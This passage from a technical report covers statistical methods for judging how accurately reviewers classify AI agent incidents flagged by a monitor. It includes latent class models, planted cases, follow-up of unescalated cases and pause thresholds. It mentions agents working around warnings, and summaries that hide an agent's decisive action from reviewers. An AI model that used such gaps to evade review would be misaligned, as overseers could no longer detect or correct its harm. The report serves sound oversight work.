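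Having reviewers rate old cases again can reveal whether their standards have drifted. Suppose a reviewer rates 40 cases again after six months and changes 10 answers. If five ratings go up and five go down, the reviewer is inconsistent but has not become more lenient. If nine of the 10 go down, drift is a more likely explanation, because random changes would produce a split that lopsided only about one time in 50. The reviewer should use the old rulebook and see only what was in the original file, because changes caused by a new rule or a newly found log could look like drift. The whole team should take part, in case everyone has drifted together.

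These comparisons show where reviewers disagree but not why. To find out why, someone has to read the disputed cases along with the reviewers' written reasons and assign a cause to each disagreement. Ideally two people would do this separately for at least some of the cases, since assigning causes is itself a matter of judgment.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | Reviewers cite the same facts but read the definition differently | Rewrite the rule and add an example from each side of the line |
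| Missing evidence | Reviewers assume different facts, and the file doesn't settle which is right | Find the missing records, or answer "cannot tell" and set a date for another look |
| Reviewer error | A reviewer overlooked a step or a clear rule, and corrects the answer on rereading | Give feedback and practice cases, or change the workload or display if many people make the same slip |
| Real ambiguity | Reviewers accept the same facts and the same reading of the rule, and still differ | Allow more than one label, and decide in advance which one determines the response |

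Checking for missing evidence first makes sense because two reviewers who have assumed different facts without saying so can appear to disagree about a rule. Mylius traced some of the widest gaps between the tool's severity ratings and a human's to sparse or inconsistent reports. In the study of incidents involving children, the reports did not support any category of harm to the individual child in 112 of the 1,331 cases.

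A missing category can cause the same trouble as an unclear rule. One classifier that Lambros and Wilson used never returned "out of scope", so it assigned a category even to the 38% or so of the 1,200 hand-labelled incidents that fit none of them. Reviewers would have to do the same if their form had no option for a flagged case that isn't an incident.

To tell error from ambiguity, the developer can point a reviewer to the relevant line of the log, without revealing the colleague's answer, and ask for a new classification. A reviewer who had missed the line will probably change the answer. If both reviewers had already seen it and keep their answers, the case may be ambiguous. Lambros and Wilson give the example of a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation. Their scheme had separate categories for misleading content, deliberate abuse of AI and the use of video to get past safety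 filters. The video fits all three, so retraining the reviewers would not reveal which single label is correct.

If reviewers disagree because their standards have drifted, retraining can be fairly simple. They could reread a fixed set of worked examples every few months and see which of their earlier ratings they would now change. This only restores the old standard, so the developer should first make sure that it wants that standard.

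### Testing whether the remedy worked

Suppose the developer sorts the 30 cases on which E and F disagreed by cause: 12 came from an unclear rule, eight from missing evidence, six from reviewer error and four from real ambiguity. If a new rule settled all 12, with both reviewers rating six of them serious and six not serious, positive agreement would rise from 0.25 to 0.55. That calculation helps the developer decide which problem to work on first, but it doesn't prove that the new rule works, because the rule was written to fit those 12 cases.

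The developer therefore needs to retest on new cases, chosen the same way as the first set. It shouldn't retest only on disputed cases. Some disagreements come from slips that won't recur, so agreement on those cases would rise even if the developer changed nothing.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.25 to 0.55, the developer would also need each test to include about 50 cases that at least one reviewer calls serious. E and F's queue of 1,000 flagged cases supplied only 35. A smaller team may have to read the new disagreements instead and check whether the old confusion has come back.

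A successful retest doesn't show that the rule is right, because reviewers could easily be consistent in applying a bad rule, such as "treat any deletion as minor if the agent calls it a clean-up".

### Consensus and recorded disagreement

A developer eventually needs one answer, because it must decide whether to keep an agent running. Discussion can also bring out facts that a reviewer missed. In the triage study, two physicians re-examined the 17 readings that the AI system had rated at least two levels above the clinicians' majority. The majority had rated nine of these "not an issue", but neither physician gave any of the 17 that rating, so the clinicians may well have overlooked something.

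The same exercise shows how consensus can hide doubt. Working separately, one physician sided with the original majority in two cases and the other in one. After they talked, neither sided with the majority in any case, and Kim and colleagues concluded that none of the 17 escalations was a genuine error. Six of the 17 counted in the system's favor even though the physicians ultimately judged that it may have gone too far. Both physicians had seen the system's reasoning and the earlier ratings before giving their own. They also did not re-examine cases in which the system had rated a reading lower than the majority did, so they could not find emergencies that it had missed.

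Leaving out disputed cases makes reviewers look more reliable than they are. To judge each clinician fairly, the researchers compared that person's ratings with those of the other two who had seen the same reading, and excluded readings on which those two disagreed. This removed between 36% and 46% of each clinician's cases. The results therefore describe the easier readings, and a developer that tested its reviewers only on undisputed incidents would have the same problem.

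The main argument for recording disagreement is that whoever has to act on a classification can see that it is uncertain when reviewers split between "serious" and "minor". A single final label hides this. Anyone who used only MIT's consensus labels for severity would not know that the initial labels of the two people who produced them had a weighted kappa of 0.31. Lambros and Wilson published the reviewer's first label, the models' consensus and the final label separately, so other researchers can check how much the labels changed.

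Recording disagreements can also become an excuse for not resolving them. If a team treats every split as a legitimate difference of opinion, nobody fixes the rule that caused it, and a manager who receives two answers may pick the more convenient one. The developer should therefore issue one working label and record the cause of the disagreement alongside the original answers. Pressing for consensus is reasonable when someone made an error or the rule was unclear, because discussion can usually settle what the rule should be. If evidence is missing, the right conclusion may be "cannot tell". If the case is truly ambiguous, forcing agreement only creates false certainty.

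Adjudicators should read each case and write down a first judgment before seeing anyone's answer. They should also get some cases on which the reviewers agreed, unlabeled and mixed in with the disputed ones. Otherwise they will never see cases where both reviewers made the same error.

### AI classifiers as further raters

A developer with too few reviewers could have a language model classify the same cases using the same rulebook. The model's answer can count as a further rating only if the model and the reviewers don't see each other's answers, and if the developer has tested the prompt on cases that weren't used to write it. A different model from the one behind the AI monitor would be better, because the same model might repeat the monitor's mistakes.

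The developer also needs to use a single version of the model and run it several times on each case. In MIT's pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same classification in repeated runs 94% of the time on average, while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so only 69% of the time. Yet Haiku was among the three models that most clearly exceeded the reviewers' agreement on severity, so a model can agree well with a consensus and still give unstable answers.

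The triage study treated five runs of its AI system as five raters and reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85. Because all five runs came from one model, this figure is comparable to one clinician's consistency over repeated readings, not to agreement among six clinicians with different training and habits.

Models sometimes agree with people more than people agree with one another. In Mengesha and colleagues' study, the language model's average kappa with the raters was 0.69 for vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots, while the raters' average kappa with each other was 0.56 and 0.68. One rater matched the model perfectly on chatbots, possibly because the model's labels had leaked to that rater, and without that pair the 0.81 would be about 0.75. The raters agreed with each other more than with the model on whether a harmful event had occurred in the vehicle incidents, with a kappa of 0.80 compared with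 0.51. The researchers describe the exercise as a sanity check with negligible statistical power.

Even a large and careful study with the same result would not show that the model was accurate. A model that always gives the most common answer will tend to agree with individual reviewers more often than they agree with each other, because reviewers depart from that answer in different ways. If the most common answer is wrong, the model will be wrong along with most of the reviewers.

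Overall agreement can also hide a large difference on the cases that matter most. The AI system in the triage study matched individual clinicians on 62.1% of readings, slightly more than they matched each other. But it classified 56 of the 467 readings as emergencies, while the clinicians' majority vote classified only 24 that way. We can't tell from agreement figures whether the extra ones were false alarms or emergencies the clinicians had missed. The physicians' review suggests that some were missed emergencies, though its design favored the system.

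When serious incidents are rare, a program that always answers "not serious" could agree with one reviewer more often than a second reviewer does. A developer should therefore check a classifier's positive agreement on "serious" with each reviewer separately, and have someone read the cases that only the classifier called serious.

A classifier may be more useful for detecting change over time than for deciding individual cases, because its standards stay roughly the same as long as its version and prompt do. Suppose that when reviewers and the classifier disagreed, each used to give the lower rating about half the time, but now the reviewers usually do. Either the reviewers have become more lenient, or the cases have changed in a way that makes the classifier rate them too high. Having the reviewers rate some of their old cases again would help show which.

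## Estimating reviewer accuracy with few or no correct labels

Reviewers who agree with each other, or with an AI classifier, may all be making the same mistake. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 serious incidents from automated summaries, and 30 of the summaries leave out the action that made the incident serious, such as an agent working around a warning. Both reviewers call those 30 incidents minor and the other 70 serious. They agree on all 100, but each has a sensitivity of only 0.70.

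The two reviewers look more accurate because they share the error. If each had independently missed 30% of the cases, they would have agreed on only 58 of the 100 (49 that both caught and nine that both missed).

To estimate reviewers' accuracy, a developer has to either find the correct labels for at least some cases or make assumptions about how reviewers' errors arise. Most of the methods come from medicine, where researchers often evaluate a test for a disease that no existing test detects perfectly.

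### Latent class models

A latent class model treats the correct label as an unknown and estimates it together with the reviewers' error rates. In the simplest version, every case is either serious or not, and each reviewer has one sensitivity and one specificity. This version also assumes that reviewers make errors independently of one another, both on serious cases and on non-serious ones.

Under these assumptions, the error rates determine how often each combination of answers should occur. If three reviewers are equally good and P is the prevalence, the share of cases that all three call serious is:

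P × sensitivity³ + (1 − P) × (1 − specificity)³

In the invented queue of 1,000 flagged cases, 20 are serious and each reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The formula gives 0.0104, or about 10 cases. A latent class model works in reverse: it starts from the number of cases with each combination of answers and searches for the prevalence and error rates that best fit those counts.

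Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for patient records, where several people may record the same fact differently. Suppose the three invented reviewers all call 10 cases serious. Exactly two of them call another 15 serious, and only one does so for another 135, with the disagreements spread evenly among the three. The algorithm then works as follows:

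1. Give each case an initial label by majority vote. The 25 cases with two or three "serious" answers count as serious and the other 975 as not serious.
2. Calculate error rates as if these labels were correct. Reviewers answered "serious" 60 times out of 75 on the 25 cases, so sensitivity is 0.80. They did so 135 times out of 2,925 on the others, so specificity is 0.954. Prevalence is 2.5%.
3. Use these rates to work out how likely each case is to be serious. A serious case would get two "serious" answers and one "not serious" with a probability of 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.20, which becomes 0.0032 after multiplying by the prevalence. The same calculation for a harmless case gives 0.0020. The probability that such a case is serious is therefore 0.0032 / 0.0052, or 62%.
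4. Recalculate the error rates with each of those 15 cases counting as 0.62 of a serious case and 0.38 of a harmless one. Then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

| Reviewers who answered "serious" | Cases | Initial label | Probability of being serious after one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 | Serious | 99% | 99% |
| Two | 15 | Serious | 62% | 53% |
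| One | 135 | Not serious | 2% | 2% |
| None | 840 | Not serious | 0.02% | 0.02% |

After about 15 rounds, the estimates settle at a sensitivity of 0.79, a specificity of 0.95 and 20 serious cases. They differ slightly from the true values because the counts were rounded to whole cases. A majority vote would have counted 25 serious cases, because it treats all 15 split decisions as serious when only about half are.

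In this example every reviewer's answer carries the same weight because the reviewers are equally accurate. Suppose instead that one of the three has a specificity of 0.999, meaning that reviewer almost never raises a false alarm. A case that only this reviewer calls serious has about a 42% chance of being serious, compared with 1% or 2% if only one of the others calls it serious. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method over majority voting when raters have different patterns of error.

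The results are still estimates. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos for detecting whether people are engaged, uses labels from this algorithm as its ground truth. An incident team that also called its estimates ground truth could easily forget that they came only from the reviewers' answers. The algorithm may also settle on a solution that isn't the best one. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of the algorithm's solution is generally hard to characterize. It therefore makes sense to run the algorithm from several starting points and compare the results.

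### Why two reviewers are not enough

Two of these reviewers would on average both call about 15 of the 1,000 cases serious, and each would call another 50 serious that the other did not. At least three very different explanations fit those numbers exactly:

| Explanation | Truly serious cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss nothing | 12 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| The true values | 20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
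| Reviewers raise no false alarms | 277 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable because even unlimited cases would not show which explanation is right. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain the problem by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent values in the data. Each reviewer adds two unknowns, sensitivity and specificity, and prevalence adds one more. The number of independent values is one less than the number of possible combinations of answers, because the total is fixed.

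| Reviewers | Unknowns | Independent counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three reviewers give just enough counts to fit the model, and four give six extra, which can be used to check how well it fits. In both cases, the data also fit a second solution in which every inferred correct label is swapped and every reviewer is wrong more often than right. The developer has to rule this out by assuming its reviewers do better than chance.

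Each case needs at least three readings, however large the team, a requirement that *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* calls the "Rule of Three". If five reviewers take cases in changing pairs, their paired ratings determine only 10 combinations of the 11 unknowns, however many cases they read. Having all five read a common set of cases solves this problem. Not every reviewer has to read every case, because the method is fairly easy to extend to incomplete sets of ratings, according to *data coding models* in the manual for the statistical program Stan.

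Researchers with only two raters need information from elsewhere. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to two language models that classified code comments. The study used 400 human labels to set the starting values and assumed that each model tends to be right. These additions let the algorithm produce an answer, but the answer probably depends a good deal on them.

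More severity levels require more data. With three reviewers and the levels "none", "minor" and "serious", the model has 20 unknowns and 26 independent counts, so it passes the counting test. But the developer has to estimate 18 error rates from a queue that may hold only 20 serious cases. In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which required estimating 60 error rates. Walter and Irwig warn that such estimates will probably be very unstable except in very large samples. An incident team would do better to merge the lower levels and estimate accuracy for "serious" alone.

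Even the two-level version gives imprecise estimates. Walter and Irwig analysed 1,692 chest X-rays of men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, each read by three radiologists looking for thickening of the lining of the lung. The estimated prevalence was 5.4%, and the radiologists missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of the true cases. Even with more than 5,000 readings, the 95% interval for the first radiologist's miss rate was about 2% to 45%. Treating the majority opinion as correct would have lowered that radiologist's estimated miss rate from 24% to 15%.

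### Using two queues

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two tests by applying both to two populations with different prevalences. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six unknowns to estimate, four error rates and two prevalences. Each population supplies three independent counts, so there are as many counts as unknowns.

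Suppose the two invented reviewers also read a queue of 1,000 cases in which 20% are serious. Each would call 200 cases serious, with an overlap of 130 cases. If they never missed a serious case and had the specificity that explained the original queue, the overlap would be 157. If they never raised a false alarm and had the sensitivity that explained the original queue, it would be 47. Only the true sensitivity and specificity explain both queues.

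Hui and Walter tested the idea on two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 people in a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. An earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had found miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, so the method's estimates were nearly right even though they didn't rely on anyone's true status.

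Incident teams are less likely to get such good results. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two reviewers who read the same transcript base their answers on the same evidence. The developer could make reviewers' errors closer to independent by pairing a reviewer who reads the transcript with one who sees only the logs of the affected systems.

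The assumption that reviewers are equally accurate in both queues is also doubtful. If a developer divides its flagged cases into those that looked serious at first glance and the rest, the serious incidents in the first group are probably the obvious ones, so reviewers would catch a larger share of them. Walter and Irwig describe a similar problem with the parasitic disease schistosomiasis. Where it is common, infections may be heavier and tests may miss fewer of them. Two products that have similar incidents at different rates would make a better pair of queues.

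The method also needs many cases. For a planned trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculated that 50,000 samples would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points. The required number depends on the prevalences, but a team that completes 50 readings a week would need more than 38 years to read 50,000 cases twice.

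### When reviewers share errors

Suppose three reviewers read the queue of 1,000, and the summary hides the decisive action in six of the 20 serious cases. The reviewers treat those six like any harmless case and have their usual error rates on the rest. Each reviewer's true sensitivity is 0.575. A latent class model would count the six hidden incidents as harmless, so it would estimate sensitivity at 0.80 and prevalence at 1.4%. That sensitivity estimate would measure how well reviewers detect incidents that look serious in the summary.

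Adding reviewers who read the same summary would not help. The model would fit the data perfectly, because the answers on the six hidden cases follow the same pattern as the answers on harmless ones.

The method can even underrate the best reviewer. If one of the three reads the full logs and catches 80% of all serious cases, including the hidden ones, the model treats that reviewer's extra catches as false alarms. It would estimate the same sensitivity for all three and a slightly lower specificity for the one who reads the logs. Walter and Irwig suspected a similar problem in their X-ray data, where one radiologist appeared less accurate than the other two. Shared errors between the other two could have produced the same result.

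*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) measured the effect of shared errors in 504,000 simulated data sets. Each had results from four tests, two of which tended to miss the same sick people. Models that assumed independent errors overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by a median of 0.094 and by as much as 0.4. Only about 18% of the 95% intervals contained the true sensitivity. With samples of 5,000 people, only about 5% did, because larger samples narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

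Okkaoglu and colleagues also tried the usual checks for shared errors. Depending on the check, between 64.5% and 74.3% of the models showed some sign of a poor fit. One common check, which looks for pairs of tests that agree more than the model predicts, flagged the right pair only 12.1% of the time and the two tests with independent errors 64.9% of the time. Fitting the model shifts its estimates to match the pair that agrees most, usually the pair with shared errors, so the poor fit shows up in other pairs. The checks performed worse when 20% of the simulated people were sick, the lowest rate simulated, than when 50% were, so they would probably do worse still in a queue where 2% of cases are serious.

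More flexible models allow for some shared errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes one called GLAD, which assigns a difficulty to each case as well as an ability to each rater. This helps when cases are so hard that reviewers are close to guessing, but not when a misleading summary leads reviewers to confidently give the same wrong answer, because their agreement makes the case look easy.

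Other models let all the reviewers' error rates rise or fall together from case to case. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend such models even when researchers aren't sure that errors are shared, because the estimates lose little precision. But according to *Latent Class Analysis*, a guide to schistosomiasis studies, data from ten or fewer tests can rarely distinguish between two common forms of shared error, and choosing one over the other can change the estimates substantially.

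A developer can at least calculate how much the answer depends on the assumption. If h is the share of serious cases that mislead every reviewer, then:

true sensitivity = (1 − h) × estimated sensitivity + h × (1 − specificity)

With an estimated sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true sensitivity is 0.73 if h is 10%, 0.58 if it is 30% and 0.43 if it is 50%. If a decision would be the same at all of these values, the developer doesn't need to know h more precisely. Otherwise it has to estimate h from something other than the reviewers' answers.

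### Getting correct labels for some cases

The most direct approach is to thoroughly investigate a random subset of cases, using evidence the reviewers did not have. Investigators might recover logs, ask the owners of affected systems what happened, or rerun the model, as Anthropic did for its cybersecurity incidents. If the summary hid the decisive action in three of 10 confirmed serious cases, the developer has a rough estimate of h.

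These labels also improve the latent class model. An investigated case keeps its confirmed label in every round of the algorithm, and the reviewers' answers determine the probabilities only for the rest. According to a US National Institutes of Health summary of work by the statisticians Albert and Dodd, correct labels for even a small percentage of cases made estimates depend little on the assumed form of shared error. In incident review, a small percentage can still mean many investigations, since investigating 10% of the invented queue at random would find only about two serious cases.

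When no evidence settles a case, a panel of experts can supply a reference label. *Use of expert panels to define the reference standard in diagnostic research* (2013) lists panels among the ways to combine incomplete information, along with latent class models and fixed rules for combining test results. An incident team could use a fixed rule such as "serious if the logs show lost data that nobody could restore". Such a rule is more repeatable than a panel but works only for harms that someone anticipated.

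A panel needs more evidence than the reviewers had, or it will repeat their errors and make them look more accurate than they are. Errors the panel makes independently of the reviewers make them look less accurate. Suppose a queue contains 20 serious incidents and roughly 1,000 harmless cases, and a panel catches 18 of the serious incidents but wrongly calls 1% of the harmless cases serious. It will label about 28 cases serious, roughly 10 of them by mistake. False alarms make up this large a share because serious incidents are rare, even though the panel is right about 99% of all cases. A reviewer with a true sensitivity of 0.80 would have called only about 15 of the 28 serious, so the developer would measure a sensitivity of 0.54.

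The same problem arises if a developer treats its most senior reviewer as always right. Walter and Irwig note a similar temptation among doctors. In one of Keddie and colleagues' simulations, the reference test missed about 35% of infections. Treating it as perfect lowered the estimated specificity of the other tests by at least 10%, because infections that they found and the reference missed were counted as false alarms. It is therefore better to treat a panel's answer as another fallible rating, unless the panel's evidence settles the case.

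Later outcomes, such as a customer's complaint or a recovered backup, can also settle a case, but they reveal some errors more readily than others. If a user reports damage from a case that a reviewer rated minor, the reviewer probably underrated it. But damage may go unreported because nobody notices it, as happened for months in Anthropic's January incident.

Escalating a case can also change its outcome. If a reviewer calls a case serious and someone stops the agent before it does damage, the escalation may look like a false alarm. The developer should judge such cases by what the agent was doing when someone stopped it.

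### Planted cases

A developer can also test reviewers by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Airport security does this with threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices them.

Suppose a developer plants 60 serious cases and its reviewers escalate 54. Their sensitivity on planted cases is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 95%. To get 60 confirmed serious cases from the hypothetical queue instead, the developer would have to fully investigate about 3,000 flagged cases.

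The interval accounts for chance variation among similar planted cases, but not for the possibility that real incidents are harder to catch. If half of the real serious incidents are as obvious as the planted ones and reviewers catch only 50% of the others, their real sensitivity is 70%, which is outside the interval. Planted cases tend to be easier because their writers usually put the decisive action in the transcript. In a real incident, the evidence may be missing or spread over several sessions.

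Reviewers may also recognise planted cases from invented company names, unusually tidy logs or a repeated plot. If they recognised 30 of the 60 and escalated all of those, they caught only 24 of the other 30, or 80%. Even unrecognised planted cases can change reviewers' behaviour. Adding 60 to the queue at once would raise the share of serious cases from 2% to 7.5%, and people tend to miss a smaller share of what they are looking for when it is more common. Spreading the planted cases over a year or more would reduce this effect.

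Research on airport screeners has dealt with some of these problems. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threats that represent the prohibited items screeners need to find. It also advises accounting for difficulty, which for luggage depends on viewing angle, overlapping objects and clutter. For incidents, the equivalents might be transcript length, how openly the agent describes its actions, and whether harm is visible in a single session.

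Past incidents that investigators have fully resolved are a good source of test cases, once the names, dates and technical details are changed. Including incidents that reviewers originally missed keeps the set from being too easy. The developer can also plant harmless cases that look alarming, to detect reviewers who would catch all 60 serious cases by escalating everything.

Where the developer inserts a test case in the pipeline determines what it tests. A handwritten summary that mentions the decisive action tests only the reviewer. If the developer instead inserts the raw transcript before the summarising tool runs, the case also tests the tool and can reveal a summary that hides the problem. When reviewers miss such a case, the developer should check whether the summary contained the information they needed to catch it before blaming them.

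Results for individual reviewers should be treated with caution because each rests on few cases. If five reviewers share the 60 planted cases, each gets 12, and the confidence interval for someone who escalates 11 of them runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. The airport research recommends pooling data before analysing it. A developer will probably need to pool each reviewer's results over many months, or judge the team as a whole.

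### Following up cases that were not escalated

Investigations usually begin with the cases that reviewers escalate, which produces what medical researchers call verification bias. In the invented queue, one reviewer calls 65 cases serious, and 16 of them are. If the developer investigates only those 65, the reviewer's sensitivity appears to be 100%, because the reviewer escalated all 16 serious incidents that the investigation found. Specificity appears to be zero, because the reviewer also escalated all 49 investigated cases that were not serious. Both figures leave out the other 935 cases, which include four serious incidents.

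The developer learns that 16 of the 65 escalations (25%) were justified, but not how many incidents were missed. Asking a senior reviewer to reread the escalated cases would not reveal the misses either. Walter and Irwig point out that each new kind of check in such a sequence adds two unknown error rates but only one new count.

To correct the bias, the developer also investigates a random sample of the cases that the reviewer did not escalate. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a method by Begg and Greenes that applies the rates found in the investigated cases to the uninvestigated ones with the same test result. If investigators check 100 of the 935 cases and find one serious incident, the developer estimates about nine among all 935. The reviewer's estimated sensitivity is then 16 / 25, or 0.64.

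The true number of missed incidents is four, and the method estimates this correctly only on average. The sample of 100 has about a 64% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimated sensitivity is still 100%. Finding none in 100 is compatible with as many as 26 missed incidents among the 935, which would mean a sensitivity of 38%.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows how unstable such corrections can be. In one simulated data set, varying the number of sick people the test had missed from zero to four made the corrected measure of accuracy range between 0.550 and 0.852, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A developer that finds only a handful of misses should report their number and pool follow-up results over several months before estimating sensitivity.

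Double review makes follow-up more efficient, because one reviewer's misses often appear among the cases that another escalated. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* covers designs where two tests screen everyone and only people with a positive result get a definitive examination. Suppose the developer investigates every case that either of two reviewers called serious, and confirms 13 incidents that both caught, three that only the first caught and three that only the second caught. Each reviewer caught 16 of the same 19 confirmed incidents, so the developer can compare them fairly.

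Counts from two reviewers can also be used to estimate how many incidents both missed, with a method that ecologists devised for counting wild animals. Walter and Irwig describe its use in breast cancer screening. The estimate is the number only one reviewer caught, multiplied by the number only the other caught, divided by the number both caught, which here is 3 × 3 / 13, or about 0.7. But the calculation again assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If the summary had hidden six of the 20 incidents from both reviewers, the estimate would still be fewer than one joint miss, when the true number was about six.

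With three reviewers, the developer could investigate all 160 cases that at least one of them called serious, plus a random 200 of the 840 that none did. If errors are independent, the 160 will contain nearly all of the 20 serious incidents, and the 200 will mainly check for shared errors. If all three reviewers missed six incidents because of the summary, the 200 have roughly a three in four chance of including at least one. Even if they include none, the 840 could still contain up to about 10 missed incidents.

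Fully investigating 360 cases would strain most teams, so the developer may have to spread the work over a year or investigate each case in stages, stopping as soon as a log or a call to the affected team gives a clear answer. It shouldn't save effort by letting investigators choose the cases that look interesting. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the usual correction works only if cases with the same test result are selected for verification at random. If investigators picked the most suspicious of the 840, they would find more missed incidents than they would in a random sample, and scaling up their results would make the reviewers look worse than they are.

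Software should therefore draw the sample. The investigators should also not know how the reviewers rated each case, because someone who knows that three colleagues saw nothing wrong may stop looking too soon.

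## Using reviewer reliability in escalation, pause and reporting decisions

Even rough estimates of reviewers' sensitivity and specificity let a developer compare rules for escalating cases. The developer can estimate how many serious incidents each rule would miss and how many false alarms it would send to investigators, then choose a rule based on how serious each kind of mistake is. The developer can also use these estimates to judge how far to trust an incident count when deciding whether to stop a training run.

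### One reviewer or two

In the invented queue of 1,000 flagged cases, 20 are serious, and each reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Suppose for now that reviewers make errors independently.

If either of two reviewers can escalate a case, a serious case is missed only when both miss it, which happens 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20). But one reviewer's mistake is enough to escalate a harmless case, so false alarms rise to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²) of the 980 harmless cases. If both reviewers have to call a case serious, they catch 64% (0.80²) of the serious cases and raise false alarms on only 0.25% (0.05²) of the harmless ones.

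| Escalate a case if | Serious cases caught | Serious cases missed | False alarms | Share of escalations that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer calls it serious | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| Either of two reviewers does | 19 | 1 | 96 | 17% |
| Both reviewers do | 13 | 7 | 2 | 84% |
| Two of three reviewers do | 18 | 2 | 7 | 72% |

The last rule looks like the best compromise, and it takes less work than three full readings of the queue because the third reviewer reads only the 100 or so cases on which the first two disagree. Requiring both reviewers to call a case serious takes even less, because the second can skip the 935 cases that the first did not call serious. The developer would still have to mix in some of those 935, or the second reviewer would know that the first had called every case serious.

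These numbers change a lot if reviewers share errors. Suppose, as before, that the summary hides the decisive action in six of the 20 serious cases. If either reviewer can escalate, they catch 14 serious cases instead of 19. If both must agree, they catch nine. Adding a third reader of the same summaries would hardly help, because requiring two of the three to agree would catch about 13. If one reviewer read the summary and the other read the full logs, catching 80% of all serious cases, letting either escalate would catch about 18.

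Shared false alarms are mostly a problem for the rule that requires both reviewers to escalate. If 20 of the 49 false alarms come from harmless cases that look alarming to everyone, that rule leaves about 21 false alarms instead of two. A developer can easily check for this by investigating the few cases that both reviewers escalated.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a case is serious, M the cost of missing a serious case and F the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the case alone costs p × M on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × F. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when:

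p > F / (F + M)

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should escalate any case with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being serious, or about 2%. The two reviewers' answers supply p:

| Reviewers who answered "serious" | Cases | Truly serious | Probability of being serious | Escalate if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 15 | 13 | 84% | 0.2 false alarms |
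| One | 100 | 6 | 6% | 15 false alarms |
| Neither | 885 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,100 false alarms |

The choice between the two-reviewer rules therefore depends on whether a miss is worse than about 15 false alarms. If investigators spend four hours on each false alarm, requiring both reviewers makes sense only if missing a serious incident is less bad than losing about 58 hours of work. Few developers would consider a miss that minor, although some may have adopted the rule without doing the calculation.

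When two reviewers split on a case, a third reviewer's answer of "serious" raises the probability that it is serious to 52%, and any other answer lowers it to 1.4%. Dropping the 1.4% cases is reasonable unless a miss is more than about 69 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, the developer should escalate every split case without a third review.

Nobody knows M precisely, and a few disastrous incidents may account for most of it, but the range in the table is wide enough that a rough estimate is often enough. The calculation also assumes that investigators give each escalation proper attention. Letting either reviewer escalate produces about 115 investigations, or 460 hours of work, and a team with time for half of that may start closing cases too quickly. The break-even points also depend on prevalence. If only two of the 1,000 cases were serious, a split case would have a 0.7%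 chance of being serious, and escalating it would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least about 150 times as bad as a false alarm.

The threshold should also depend on the response. Suppose that wrongly pausing one agent wastes two hours of work, while letting it continue after a real incident would cause 1,000 hours of damage. The developer should pause it at any probability above 0.2%, so one reviewer's answer of "serious" is more than enough. Wrongly pausing every similar agent might waste 2,000 hours, while failing to pause them after a real incident might cause 4,000 hours of damage. The developer should therefore pause them all only if the probability is above 33%. One "serious" answer, which implies a probability of 25%, would not justify this, but two would. A sensible procedure is to let any reviewer stop a single agent immediately and to get a second opinion while it is stopped.

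Sometimes even one reviewer is too slow. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In those cases, the developer has to let the AI monitor stop the agent, and the reviewer decides whether to restart it. The same formula applies, with the monitor's error rates in place of the reviewers'.

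### Correcting the incident rate

One reviewer in the invented queue calls 65 of the 1,000 cases serious, or 6.5%. The true rate is 2%. The observed rate mixes correct answers with false alarms:

observed rate = P × sensitivity + (1 − P) × (1 − specificity)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the solution for P, the true prevalence, in 1978, for use with medical screening tests:

P = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

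Here that gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 2.0%. The formula is only as good as the error rates that go into it, and when incidents are rare it depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity:

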